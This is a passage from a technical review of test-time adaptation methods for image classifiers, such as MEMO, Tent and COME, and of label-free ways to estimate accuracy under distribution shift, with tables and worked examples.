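Marginal entropy is the copies' mean entropy plus their disagreement, so step 3 pushes the network towards giving the same confident answer for every copy. Where possible, MEMO also adjusts the normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network using means and variances recorded during training. It mixes these with the means and variances from the test image, which get a weight of 1/17.

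Zhang, Levine and Finn tested MEMO on five shifted test sets, two based on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. ImageNet-C contains artificially corrupted photographs, ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that classifiers often mislabel. The table shows errors (lower is better) for ResNet-50, a standard network, and for a small vision transformer designed to be robust. The ImageNet-C errors are scaled so that an older network scores 100, and the others are percentages.

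| Method | ResNet-50: C | R | A | Transformer: C | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 76.7 | 63.9 | 100.0 | 49.4 | 52.3 | 73.9 |
| Averaging over copies, no update | 77.9 | 61.3 | 98.4 | 53.0 | 49.0 | 68.9 |
| Normalisation from one image | 71.4 | 61.1 | 99.4 | 48.0 | 51.1 | 74.4 |
| MEMO | 69.9 | 58.8 | 99.1 | 40.6 | 43.8 | 69.8 |
| Tent, never reset | 54.4 | 57.7 | 99.8 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 82.1 |

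MEMO improved on the unadapted model in every column, but the gradient step did not always account for most of the gain. On ImageNet-C, normalisation alone gave 5.3 of the 6.8 points gained with ResNet-50, but only 1.4 of the 8.8 gained with the transformer. On ImageNet-A, averaging the predictions over the copies worked better than MEMO for both networks. MEMO did better than averaging with a much larger network pretrained on billions of Instagram images (43.2% error against 49.1%).

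Agreement between the copies also mattered less than confidence. Zhang, Levine and Finn tried minimising the mean entropy of the separate predictions, which ignores disagreement between them. The transformer then scored 41.2 on ImageNet-C and 44.2 on ImageNet-R, only slightly worse than with the full method, and it did slightly better on ImageNet-A.

The method is slow. With 64 copies, ResNet-50 took 0.97 seconds per image, compared with 0.03 seconds for normalisation alone. Using four copies reduced this to 0.10 seconds and kept much of the benefit.

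### A batch at a time

*TENT* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) introduces Tent, short for "test entropy", which minimises the average entropy of a model's predictions on a batch of different test images, without making altered copies of them. Wang and colleagues chose entropy because more confident predictions are more often right, and because stronger corruption raises entropy. Tent replaces the training statistics in the normalisation layers with those of the current batch. The gradient step then changes only the scales and shifts in these layers, which are less than 1% of the network's parameters, and takes effect from the next batch.

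As with MEMO, much of Tent's gain can come from updating the normalisation statistics. On the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the new statistics alone reduced the error from 40.8% to 17.3%, and entropy minimisation reduced it further to 14.3%. On ImageNet-C, the error was 49.9% with new statistics alone and 44.0% with Tent.

The table above shows that Tent beat MEMO by a wide margin for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. A batch of 64 images with the same kind of corruption reveals much more about that corruption than a single image does. The photographs in ImageNet-A have no corruption in common, and Tent increased the transformer's error on them by 8.2 points. Tent also increased the error from 71.3% to 79.8% on a harder shift, from handwritten digits to house numbers.

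### Two kinds of trivial solution

Minimising the entropy of a single prediction is not useful by itself. *CAMA* (2026) proves that if the logits can move freely, a gradient step on the entropy widens the gap between the top class and every other class, so the model only becomes more confident in the same answer.

MEMO avoids this by averaging predictions over the copies, so copies that favour another class can change the answer. Tent avoids it by adjusting one set of parameters for a whole batch, so a change that makes one photograph's prediction more confident also affects the others and may change their predicted classes.

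*Semantic Anchor Transport* (2024) points out that a network that always predicts "cat" also minimises the average entropy, and neither safeguard rules it out. *CAMA* shows how a network can reach this state gradually. If every image in a batch has the same top class and the average entropy is L, that class has an average probability of at least e⁻ᴸ. This bound is already 0.90 at L = 0.1, and it approaches 1 as training reduces L.

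MEMO is protected mainly by step 5, which undoes the update after each image. One gradient step on one image rarely does serious damage, but when Zhang, Levine and Finn let the changes accumulate over many images, the model tended to predict one label with maximal confidence whatever the input. Tent relies on adjusting very few parameters, which slows this collapse but does not always prevent it.

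Another protection is to reward varied predictions across inputs. SHOT, described in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), minimises the entropy of each prediction while maximising the entropy of the average prediction over the batch. The second term resembles MEMO's loss with the sign reversed, but it averages over different images instead of copies of one image. Like the class-frequency constraints used in semi-supervised learning, it can do harm when most of the images really belong to one class, such as cats.

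In experiments on medical images and ImageNet, *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) found that models were more likely to collapse the further their predicted class frequencies were from the true ones before adaptation.

### When most copies are wrong

Suppose a photograph shows a cat, and a two-class model gives "dog" probabilities of 0.80, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.30 for four copies. The average is 0.65, and the marginal entropy is 0.647. Write pⱼ for the probability of "dog" on copy j, p̄ for the average and N for the number of copies. A gradient step of size η raises the "dog" logit of copy j by

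(η/N) · pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · log(p̄/(1 − p̄))

and lowers the "cat" logit by the same amount. The logarithm is positive whenever the average favours "dog", so all four copies move towards "dog", including the one that was right. If the logits could move independently, a step with η = 10 would have this effect:

| Copy | Probability of "dog" before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
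| 3 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The update lowers the marginal entropy to 0.561, as intended, but it can also make a correct prediction wrong. MEMO's final prediction is for the original photograph. Suppose the model initially gave that photograph a probability of 0.55 for "cat", the correct label. If the change in the shared weights shifts the photograph's logits by about as much as those of the copies, the probability of "dog" rises from 0.45 to 0.59, and MEMO wrongly predicts "dog".

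Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, derive the formula for any number of classes. They note that a copy with a completely confident prediction has no influence on the gradient, because pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is zero. They also note that a near-tie still gives the update a direction. With an average of 0.51, the logarithm is only 0.04, so a plain gradient step would be small. But Adam, a widely used optimiser, in effect uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient in its first step, so a narrow majority can move the weights as far as a large one.

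### Accuracy rises and then falls

The argument for Tent suggests that it works by reinforcing predictions that are already right. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this by removing the images that produced those predictions. They adapted a network to noisy ImageNet photographs for up to 1,000 steps and measured its accuracy on separate photographs with the same noise. When they used all the images for adaptation, accuracy rose by 12.38 percentage points. When they removed the 45% that the network had initially classified correctly, it still rose by 10.50 points. When they removed every image whose true class was among the network's top ten guesses, it rose by 7.88 points.

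They explain this through the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent images. Entropy minimisation pulls the embeddings into tighter clusters. At first, the clusters stay close to the average embeddings of the training classes, and accuracy improves. After many more steps, they remain tight but drift away from the training classes, and accuracy falls.

Press and colleagues followed this over 50,000 steps on three collections of corrupted images. Clustering improved in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling. During the decline, larger increases in distance from the training classes went with larger drops in accuracy (correlation −0.79). The number of steps before the decline varied between datasets, so no single stopping point is safe for all of them.

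Entropy doesn't show when to stop adapting, because it keeps falling while accuracy declines. It can also be nearly the same for two finished runs with very different accuracies. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) adapted a model to blurred images twice, changing only the random seed. One run ended with an entropy of 0.247 and an accuracy of 45.1%, and the other with an entropy of 0.241 and an accuracy of 34.6%.

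### Filtering out bad examples

Updating only on confident predictions is a less reliable precaution once a model has adapted for a long time, because the model can then be confident about almost everything. In *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, Lee, Das and colleagues (2023) ran Tent on corrupted CIFAR-10 images for 50 rounds, each covering 15 kinds of corruption, without resetting the model. Its confidence then separated right predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 58.29%, where 50% is chance.

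The change in confidence was much more informative. For each image, Lee and colleagues compared the probabilities that the original and adapted models gave to the class the original model had predicted. The difference had an AUROC of 89.42%. Although every update is meant to raise confidence, it usually fell when the original model's prediction was wrong. Updates from correct predictions of the same class tend to move the shared weights in similar directions, and they outweigh updates from wrong predictions, which move the weights in other directions.

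This seems hard to reconcile with the finding that Tent still works without any of the images the model initially classified correctly. Timing may partly explain the difference, since Press and colleagues measured an early gain, while Lee and colleagues looked at a model after a very long run.

The resulting filter updates the model only on images for which confidence in the original prediction has not fallen. It requires keeping the original model and running it on every image. The table gives average errors on three corrupted datasets, first with only the known classes and then with images from unknown classes mixed in:

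| Method | Known only, 1 round | Known only, 50 rounds | Mixed, 1 round | Mixed, 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47.2% | 47.2% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 38.6% | 38.6% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Tent | 39.0% | 62.1% | 51.3% | 89.9% |
| Tent with the filter | 36.2% | 37.9% | 39.3% | 40.5% |

Without the filter, Tent became much worse than no adaptation over a long run, and within a single round when the test inputs included unknown classes. The filter prevented nearly all of this damage, but entropy minimisation still added little. After 50 rounds, filtered Tent was only 0.7 points better than updating the normalisation statistics alone, and with unknown classes it was no better.

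A model's confidence can also be misleading before adaptation begins. In the Waterbirds dataset, the kind of bird is usually, but not always, linked to the background. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) found that, within the group of images on which a model did worst, the quarter with the lowest-entropy predictions had the lowest accuracy. The model often relied on the background. Several adaptation methods therefore did worse on this group than the unadapted model.

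The paper's remedy, DeYO, reverses the usual stability test. It destroys the object's shape, for example by cutting the image into patches and shuffling them, and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. If the probability barely falls, the prediction probably depends on something other than the object, so DeYO leaves the image out of the update. DeYO did better than the unadapted model on Waterbirds. The test assumes that shape identifies the class, which would be a poor assumption for classes defined by texture or colour.

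### Starting again

Resetting the model to its original weights limits how far it can drift, but also discards what it has learned. RDumb, a method by Press and others, compromises by resetting every 1,000 steps. In the MEMO experiments with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, Tent had a mean corruption error of 54.4 when it adapted continuously and 64.7 when it was reset after every batch.

In *COME*, Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024) show that the value of resets depends on the method. They adapted a vision transformer to the strongest corruptions in ImageNet-C, either resetting it before each of the 15 kinds or continuing through all of them. Without adaptation, its accuracy was 39.8%. Tent averaged 52.8% with resets and 59.8% without them, so adapting to one corruption evidently helped with the next.

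SAR, a later method that skips images with high entropy, instead did worse in the continuous run, averaging 30.4% compared with 54.2% with fresh starts. Its accuracy was still above 50% on the eighth corruption, snow, then fell to 26.5% on frost and 0.1% on fog, and never recovered. A test on only the first eight corruptions would have shown little sign of the collapse.

### Limiting confidence

COME, the method proposed in the same paper, changes the loss. Ordinary entropy minimisation can make a model more confident just by scaling up all its logits. COME holds the overall size of the logits fixed during each gradient step, so the step can change only their relative values.

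COME also adds a "don't know" option. For K classes with logits z₁, …, z_K, let S be the sum of their exponentials. COME assigns a share (eᶻᵏ − 1)/S to each class k and the remaining share K/S to "don't know", and minimises the entropy of all K + 1 shares. The logits of 1.95, 0.70 and 0 from the first example in the opening section give shares of 0.60 to cat, 0.10 to dog, 0 to fox and 0.30 to "don't know". If the evidence for every class is weak, adaptation can lower the loss by raising the "don't know" share instead of the share of an arbitrary class.

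Replacing ordinary entropy with this loss improved four methods in both settings:

| Method | Fresh starts: entropy | Fresh starts: COME | Continuous: entropy | Continuous: COME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 52.8% | 61.2% | 59.8% | 63.2% |
| SAR | 54.2% | 64.2% | 30.4% | 65.1% |
| EATA | 62.1% | 64.5% | 65.2% | 66.3% |
| CoTTA | 46.1% | 49.1% | 56.3% | 60.5% |

EATA gained the least, perhaps because it already filters images and penalises large changes to the original weights. MEMO, which resets after every image anyway, improved only from 42.3% to 43.2%. COME also helped when half the test images came from unknown classes. Under milder corruption, it raised Tent's average accuracy on the known classes from 68.6% to 71.0%.

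Most of the average improvement came from fixing the size of the logits. For Tent, this alone raised accuracy from 52.8% to 60.9%, while the "don't know" option alone did not help. The two together helped most on the hardest corruption, raising accuracy from 10.6% to 51.7%. Zhang, Bian and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the model's confidence, but it is very loose. With ten classes and a "don't know" share of at most 1, the limit is never below 0.9996, so the support for COME comes from the experiments.

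### Vision-language models

CLIP and similar models need only the names of the classes, so users often apply them to kinds of image for which they have no labels. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) applies MEMO's loss to these models. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) explains that TPT makes many altered copies of an image, keeps those with the most confident predictions and minimises the entropy of the average of those predictions. It does this by adjusting the text prompt that accompanies the class names, leaving the network unchanged.

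Many later methods reported improvements on TPT, often using different prompts or versions of CLIP. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 methods on 15 datasets using the same code. On ten specialised datasets, covering subjects such as flowers, aircraft and satellite images, a CLIP model averaged 55.8% accuracy without adaptation and 57.8% with TPT. None of the six newer single-image methods did better than TPT. Methods that also used information from earlier test images reached up to 59.4%. On ImageNet and four shifted versions of it, CLIP averaged 44.2%, TPT 47.2% and the best method 48.1%.

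These gains came at a cost in calibration. On the ten specialised datasets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 5.7 points to 11.3 with TPT. For ECALP, the most accurate method on these datasets, it was 32.2. The models also became slightly worse at recognising images from unknown classes, with TPT reducing the AUROC from 66.2% to 64.6%. When such images appeared among the test inputs, most methods lost little accuracy on the known classes, and the largest average drop was 2.1 points. (Malicious inputs did more damage, as a later section explains.)

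Sheng and colleagues adapted to each dataset separately, so their results provide little evidence about long runs in which conditions keep changing. *Ramen* (2026) reports that existing methods do worse when the test images come from several sources at once. For each new image, its method selects earlier images that seem to come from a similar source, balances their predicted classes and adapts the model only to those.

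The gradient step may be unnecessary for these models. Sukumar and Thayasiyam measured the effect of each stage of the TPT recipe on ImageNet-A while keeping the others fixed. Choosing which copies to keep raised accuracy by 18.94 percentage points and the way of combining them raised it by 2.13, while the gradient step lowered it by 0.03. They also tried MEMO's step in 54 configurations, and it never improved the averaged prediction. The original MEMO results are compatible with this, since they came from ordinary classifiers and were based on the prediction for the unaltered image.

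Choosing copies by confidence helps little when the average prediction is wrong but the model classifies at least one copy correctly. Such cases made up between 49% and 73% of the errors. For these images, low entropy identified the correct copies no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.503. Keeping the most confident copies gave an accuracy of 20.2%, compared with 17.2% for random copies and 84.0% for copies selected using the true labels.

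Sukumar and Thayasiyam considered both entropy and how much of the original image each cropped copy contained, which doesn't depend on the model's predictions. This raised accuracy over entropy alone on 14 of 15 datasets, with an average gain of 0.98 points across all 15. They tested two explanations for the improvement and rejected both.

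## Stability as an estimate of accuracy

Someone running a classifier on unlabelled images might use a stability score to find the predictions that are probably wrong, so that a person can check them, or to estimate the classifier's accuracy on the whole collection. Finding errors requires wrong predictions to score lower than right ones within a collection, while estimating accuracy requires the average score to rise and fall with accuracy across models or collections. Stability is a poor guide to individual errors on ordinary images and a better guide to overall accuracy, although confidence-based scores often do better at both.

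### Scoring a single prediction

Kalita and Singh make six mildly altered copies of each image. They rotate it by two degrees, raise its brightness or contrast by a tenth, add faint noise, blur it lightly or compress it as a JPEG. Label stability, S, is the share of the copies on which the model keeps its original answer. Confidence deviation, D, is the average change in the model's confidence, whichever class comes out on top:

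D = (1/6) Σₖ |c − cₖ|

Here c is the confidence on the original image and cₖ the confidence on copy k. The consistency score combines the two with equal weight:

C = ½S + ½(1 − D)

Suppose a model answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.70. On five of six copies it still answers "cat", with confidences of 0.68, 0.72, 0.66, 0.64 and 0.60, and on the sixth it answers "dog" with 0.50. Then S is 5/6, D is 0.073 and C is 0.88. If the model had answered "dog" with 0.70 on the sixth copy, that copy would have added nothing to D, and C would have been higher, at 0.90, even though the contradiction is stronger. Kalita and Singh tried definitions of D without this flaw, but the results barely changed.

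### What a changed answer implies

A copy can change the model's answer only if it moves the logits far enough to close the gap between the top two classes. Write z for the logits of the original image, Δ for the change in the logits on the copy, and γ for the logit margin. Suppose the original answer is class a and the copy's answer is class b. Then b's logit on the copy is at least as high as a's:

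z_b + Δ_b ≥ z_a + Δ_a

Rearranging gives Δ_b − Δ_a ≥ z_a − z_b. The right-hand side is at least γ, because no class comes closer to a than the runner-up does. The left-hand side is at most |Δ_a| + |Δ_b|. For any two numbers u and v, (|u| + |v|)² is at most 2(u² + v²), so

γ ≤ |Δ_a| + |Δ_b| ≤ √2 · √(Δ_a² + Δ_b²) ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the whole vector of changes. The photograph in the opening section had logits of 1.95, 0.70 and 0 and a margin of 1.25, so no copy can change its answer unless the logits move by at least 1.25/√2, or 0.88. The smallest change that does so lowers the cat logit by 0.625 and raises the dog logit by the same amount.

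Whether an answer changes therefore depends on the original logits and on how the copy moves them. Confidence and the margin already come from the original logits, so stability can add information only through the movement. Two photographs can have identical logits even though only one is classified correctly. If the perturbations tend to move both sets of logits in the same way, both answers are equally likely to change, so counting the changes can't show which is correct. Kalita and Singh prove more generally that if the changes in the logits are independent of correctness given the original logits, no score that includes stability can have a higher AUROC than the best score computed from the original logits alone.

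To test this condition, they sorted images into ten groups by margin and measured, within each group, how well the size of the logit change separated right predictions from wrong ones. The AUROC averaged 0.515 over 84 runs and was above 0.5 in only 37 of them. Among images with similar margins, the perturbations changed the logits by about the same amount for right and wrong predictions.

### Confidence does better on clean images

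Kalita and Singh compared the scores in 201 evaluations, most using 1,000 images drawn from sets of everyday photographs, landscapes and retinal scans. The table gives the average AUROC for separating right predictions from wrong ones. "Frozen" networks keep the features they learned on ImageNet, and only their final layer learns the new task.

| Models | Evaluations | Confidence | Consistency score | Label stability alone |
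|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen architectures on CIFAR-10 | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of five final layers | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

Confidence did better than consistency in every family. For the frozen convolutional networks, consistency's deficit of 0.057 has a 95% interval from 0.043 to 0.073, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Consistency also needs seven passes through the network instead of one, and it ran 7.9 to 15.2 times slower.

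Label stability rarely caught errors that the stronger score missed, so it was of little use as a supplement. Adding it to a statistical model that already used confidence and the margin changed the model's AUROC by 0.001. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, where a second score would be most valuable, label stability was at chance, with an AUROC of 0.508, while the margin reached 0.773.

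Stronger perturbations did not help either. On the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, raising the strength of all six perturbations in steps lowered the consistency score's AUROC from 0.903 to 0.755. How much a perturbation alters an image is a poor guide to its effect on predictions. JPEG compression altered the pixels of CIFAR-10 images about half as much as the brightness change did, but it changed 21.7% of the frozen convolutional networks' predictions, compared with 2.8% for brightness.

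### Averaging copies instead of comparing them

One score based on altered copies did beat ordinary confidence. Kalita and Singh averaged the model's predictions over flipped and slightly shifted copies and used the confidence of the averaged prediction. This score had an AUROC of 0.939 on the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 0.920 for ordinary confidence, but it only matched ordinary confidence on the thirteen architectures, at 0.865. Scoring by the share of the same copies on which the model gave the same answer reached an AUROC of just 0.742, so the copies were much more useful for averaging than for measuring agreement.

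The earlier model of a prediction on copy i, y + b + eᵢ, helps explain the difference. Confidence is informative because it reflects how strongly the model favours its top class, and averaging over copies preserves this because it shrinks only the random part, eᵢ. Comparing copies cancels y + b and leaves only the random part, and the test at equal margins suggests that this part is about as large for right predictions as for wrong ones.

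### A guarantee about stability from the margin alone

The inequality between the margin and the logit change also makes it possible to predict which answers will stay the same without perturbing the image at all. The procedure needs a sample of unlabelled images:

1. For each sample image, compute the logits on all six copies and record R, which is √2 times the largest logit change.
2. Choose a tolerable risk β and take a high value of R as the threshold. With 1,000 images and β = 0.05, it is the 951st smallest.
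3. Certify a new image if its logit margin is above the threshold.

The answer for a certified image can change only if the image's R is above the threshold. If a new image comes from the same source as the sample, its R is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, and only 50 of these are above the threshold. The chance that an image is certified and its answer still changes is therefore at most 5%.

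This bound held in all 84 of Kalita and Singh's runs, and the highest rate they saw at β = 0.05 was 0.3%. The rule is cautious, certifying 23% of images on average and only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images for the convolutional networks. A threshold from clean data certified fewer than 1% of corrupted images. The guarantee covers stability, not accuracy, although certified predictions were more accurate (98.9% correct, compared with 82.6% for the others). That difference comes from the margin, which is high for certified images by definition.

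### The exception for noisy images

Stability should become informative when the original logits are distorted, because the same high confidence can then come from a clear picture of a cat or from the distortion. Kalita and Singh looked for such cases by testing 14 fully trained networks on the 19 kinds of corruption in CIFAR-10-C. Across all corruptions, consistency still did slightly worse than confidence (0.828 against 0.835). However, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's on the four kinds of noise, and about 0.04 lower on blurred images.

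Noise was also where the networks were most overconfident, with an average confidence 38 percentage points above their accuracy. Across the 19 corruptions, the benefit of adding stability to confidence closely followed the degree of overconfidence, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The most useful single perturbation under noise was blur, which on its own reached an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes after blurring probably depended on it. (Images that an attacker has altered are a similar exception, which a later section covers.)

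To use this in practice, a monitoring system has to decide how much weight to give stability and how much to give confidence. Kalita and Singh fitted that combination on labelled images from different sources and measured how much stability improved error detection under noise:

| Labelled images used to fit the combination | Gain in AUROC under noise |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 0.13 |
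| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Clean images | 0.009 |
| Only corruptions other than noise | 0.002 |

The gain almost disappeared unless the labelled images included some noise. A combination fitted on the other families made detection worse by 0.046 for blur. The consistency score needs no fitting, so someone who knows that a camera produces noisy images could use it in place of the margin. But when the type of shift is unknown, relying on stability could make detection worse.

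### Effective invariance

For a whole collection of images, the evidence is more favourable. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, define a score that combines agreement with confidence. If a model gives an image and its altered copy the same class, with confidences p and p′, the effective invariance is

EI = √(p · p′)

and if the classes differ, it is zero. A photograph that gets "cat" with 0.70 and whose rotated copy gets "cat" with 0.60 scores 0.65. If a compressed copy gets "dog", that pair scores zero whatever the confidences. The score for a model is the average over all the images in a test set. Deng, Gould and Zheng used rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and, separately, the removal of colour.

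They computed it for 150 ImageNet classifiers on eight test sets, including sketches, artistic renditions and blurred photographs. For rotation, more accurate models had higher scores on every test set they plotted, with correlations above 0.915. For removing colour, the correlations were above 0.840. These figures use the logit of accuracy a, log(a/(1 − a)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On two very hard test sets, where 83 of the models were right less than 20% of the time, the correlations stayed above 0.88, although the rank correlations fell as low as 0.70.

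The relationship also held for a single model across different test sets. For each of three networks, the correlation between accuracy and effective invariance across the many corrupted versions of ImageNet exceeded 0.93. This form of the relationship matters for monitoring because an operator could fit a line relating accuracy to effective invariance on labelled corrupted images, then use it to estimate accuracy from the effective invariance measured on new unlabelled images.

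Both parts of the score contribute. Average confidence alone did not track accuracy well on the shifted test sets, and agreement alone tracked it less well than the combination did. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions was a much worse predictor. Its correlation with accuracy was negative, as expected, on ordinary ImageNet photographs (−0.86), but lay between −0.30 and 0.13 on three shifted test sets. Predictions on hard images are often spread over many classes, and two such predictions can have a low divergence even when the top class changes.

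Kalita and Singh found a weaker relationship, a correlation of 0.586 between accuracy and average consistency for four convolutional networks on four datasets. Their perturbations were far milder than a quarter turn, so every network's average consistency was above 0.91, which left little variation to relate to accuracy. They also pooled datasets, including a set of retinal scans with unusually many stable errors, while Deng, Gould and Zheng compared models on one test set at a time.

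### Estimates from confidence

A correlation shows which of two models is probably better but doesn't estimate the accuracy of either. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence over the unlabelled images, which is too high if the model is overconfident. A common correction, called difference of confidences, measures the gap between confidence and accuracy on labelled images from the original source and subtracts it from the new average. If the model was 80% accurate on those images with an average confidence of 85%, and its average confidence on the unlabelled images is 75%, the corrected estimate is 70%.

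Average thresholded confidence (ATC) instead uses a confidence threshold, t. Because the model is right on 80% of the labelled images, t is set so that 80% of those images have confidence above it. The estimated accuracy on the new images is the share with confidence above t. Some predictions above t can be wrong, and the estimate will still be correct as long as an equal number below t are right, because the two errors cancel.

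Kalita and Singh tested stability as an estimate of accuracy on CIFAR-10 images they had corrupted themselves. ATC had an average error of 4.9 percentage points, and average confidence had an error of 9.1 points. Replacing confidence with the consistency score in ATC raised its error to 12.4 points.

In the same study, accuracy on clean labelled images had a rank correlation of 0.99 with accuracy under unseen corruptions across thirteen networks. Adding consistency on clean images did not improve predictions of accuracy under corruption. If labelled data from the original source exist, accuracy on them is the obvious way to choose between models before deployment.

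### Estimates from disagreement between models

Another approach compares separately trained models instead of altered copies. Two networks trained on the same task often disagree on about as many test images as each gets wrong. This follows from a kind of calibration. Suppose that, for each photograph in a certain group, 80% of trained networks would answer "cat" and 20% "dog", and that 80% of these photographs do show cats and 20% show dogs. Two randomly chosen networks disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32. One randomly chosen network is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.32.

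The equality fails when the networks' votes stop matching the true frequencies. If only 60% of the photographs show cats, the error rises to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.44, but the disagreement stays at 0.32. Such mismatches tend to occur under distribution shift. *Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation* (Lee, Woo et al., 2023) describes the method as suitable only for data from the original source.

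One way to estimate a model's accuracy without true labels is to compare its predictions with pseudo-labels. The share of images on which the two disagree differs from the model's true error rate by at most the error rate of the pseudo-labels. If the pseudo-labels are wrong on 5% of images and the model disagrees with them on 20%, its error rate is between 15% and 25%. The pseudo-labels therefore have to be more accurate than the model's own predictions. If they are just the model's predictions on slightly altered copies of the images, the disagreement rate only measures how often its predictions change, and leaves out every error it repeats on the altered copy.

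Lee, Woo and colleagues tested this on 192 networks trained to recognise office objects in photographs from Amazon. They made pseudo-labels by comparing each new image with the average features of each predicted class. The estimates were off by 3.1 points on other Amazon photographs and by up to 9.4 points on pictures from a webcam or a digital camera. Their full method adapts a copy of the model to the new images, using techniques like those in the previous section, then counts how often the two models disagree.

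### How the estimates compare

In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran nine existing estimators and their own on 18 groups of shifted test data. The table shows some of the average errors, in percentage points. The first three columns of results are for artificially corrupted images.

| Estimator | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 200-class ImageNet | All 18 groups |
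|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 14.2 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 12.3 |
| ATC | 14.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 8.5 |
| Disagreement between models | 8.6 | 7.7 | 30.2 | 14.9 |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 9.6 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| FRAP, with CLIP | 3.2 | 4.8 | 10.0 | 6.5 |

Disagreement between models did better than confidence thresholds on all four groups based on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but much worse on the other groups. Optimal transport measures how far the model's predicted probabilities would have to move to match the expected class frequencies. FRAP, in the last row, is the paper's own method. It measures how well the model's prediction agrees with a mixture of that prediction and one from CLIP, the image-and-caption model, and then applies a threshold as ATC does.

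FRAP is based on the idea that a model's agreement with itself can rise while its predictions are consistently wrong, so an estimate should include a source that doesn't share the model's errors. The results support this only in part. When random predictions replaced CLIP's, the average error was 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's, so CLIP's knowledge accounts for about 1.6 points of improvement. On handwritten digits, FRAP's error was 12.4 points, compared with 2.0 for plain average confidence.

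### Predictions that crowd into a few classes

A confidence score is computed for each image separately, so it can miss a pattern that is obvious across the whole collection. For example, a model that confidently answers "cat" for nearly every photograph scores very well. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 label-free scores, including some that also measure how widely predictions spread over the classes.

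The nuclear norm was the most reliable. It is the sum of the singular values of a table of predictions, with one row per image and one column per class, divided here by the largest possible sum. This score penalises both uncertain predictions and collapse onto one class. With two classes, a model that is confident and divides the images equally between them scores 1. A model that confidently gives every image the same class scores 0.71, and one that gives both classes equal probability for every image scores 0.5.

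| Score | One model on different test sets (R²) | Different models on one test set (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.863 | 0.656 |
| ATC | 0.891 | 0.760 |
| Optimal transport | 0.971 | 0.848 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.984 | 0.883 |

R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight line through the scores explains. ATC ranked models well on ImageNet and its variants, with an average rank correlation of 0.942, but this fell to 0.551 on three datasets of tissue slides, wildlife photographs and pictures in different styles. On very noisy CIFAR-10 images it was only 0.220, while the nuclear norm reached 0.939. This is consistent with Kalita and Singh's finding that noise inflated confidence more than other corruptions did.

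Like the class-frequency constraints in earlier sections, the nuclear norm goes wrong if most of the images actually belong to a few classes. In one test, it became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common one, while average confidence stayed closely tied to accuracy at every level of imbalance.

### Changes in the mix of classes

Estimating accuracy as the share of predictions above a single confidence threshold has a related weakness, which is that the estimate can become wrong when the mix of predicted classes changes. Suppose a model's "common disease" predictions are right 90% of the time and its "rare disease" predictions 85% of the time, but it is overconfident about the common disease, so 95% of its "common disease" predictions exceed the threshold and only 40% of its "rare disease" predictions do. If nine predictions in ten are for the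 common disease, the estimate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40%, or 89.5%, which matches the true accuracy. At a clinic where the model predicts each disease equally often, the estimate falls to 67.5%, while the true accuracy is 87.5%.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, avoid this by fitting a separate threshold for each predicted class. They tested it on two versions of the CIFAR datasets with very uneven classes and on skin-lesion photographs from seven other collections, 197 shifts in all. The average error fell from 4.4 to 3.5 points for ATC, and from 4.5 to 2.9 for a variant that first recalibrates the confidences. When a test set contained only the two rarest classes, separate thresholds reduced the methods' average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large to be of much use.

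In radar detection, average confidence also estimates performance less accurately as the detector's predicted class frequencies move away from the expected ones. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses optimal transport with the training data's class frequencies as the reference, and most of its estimation errors are below 10 points. The method works only while those frequencies still apply.

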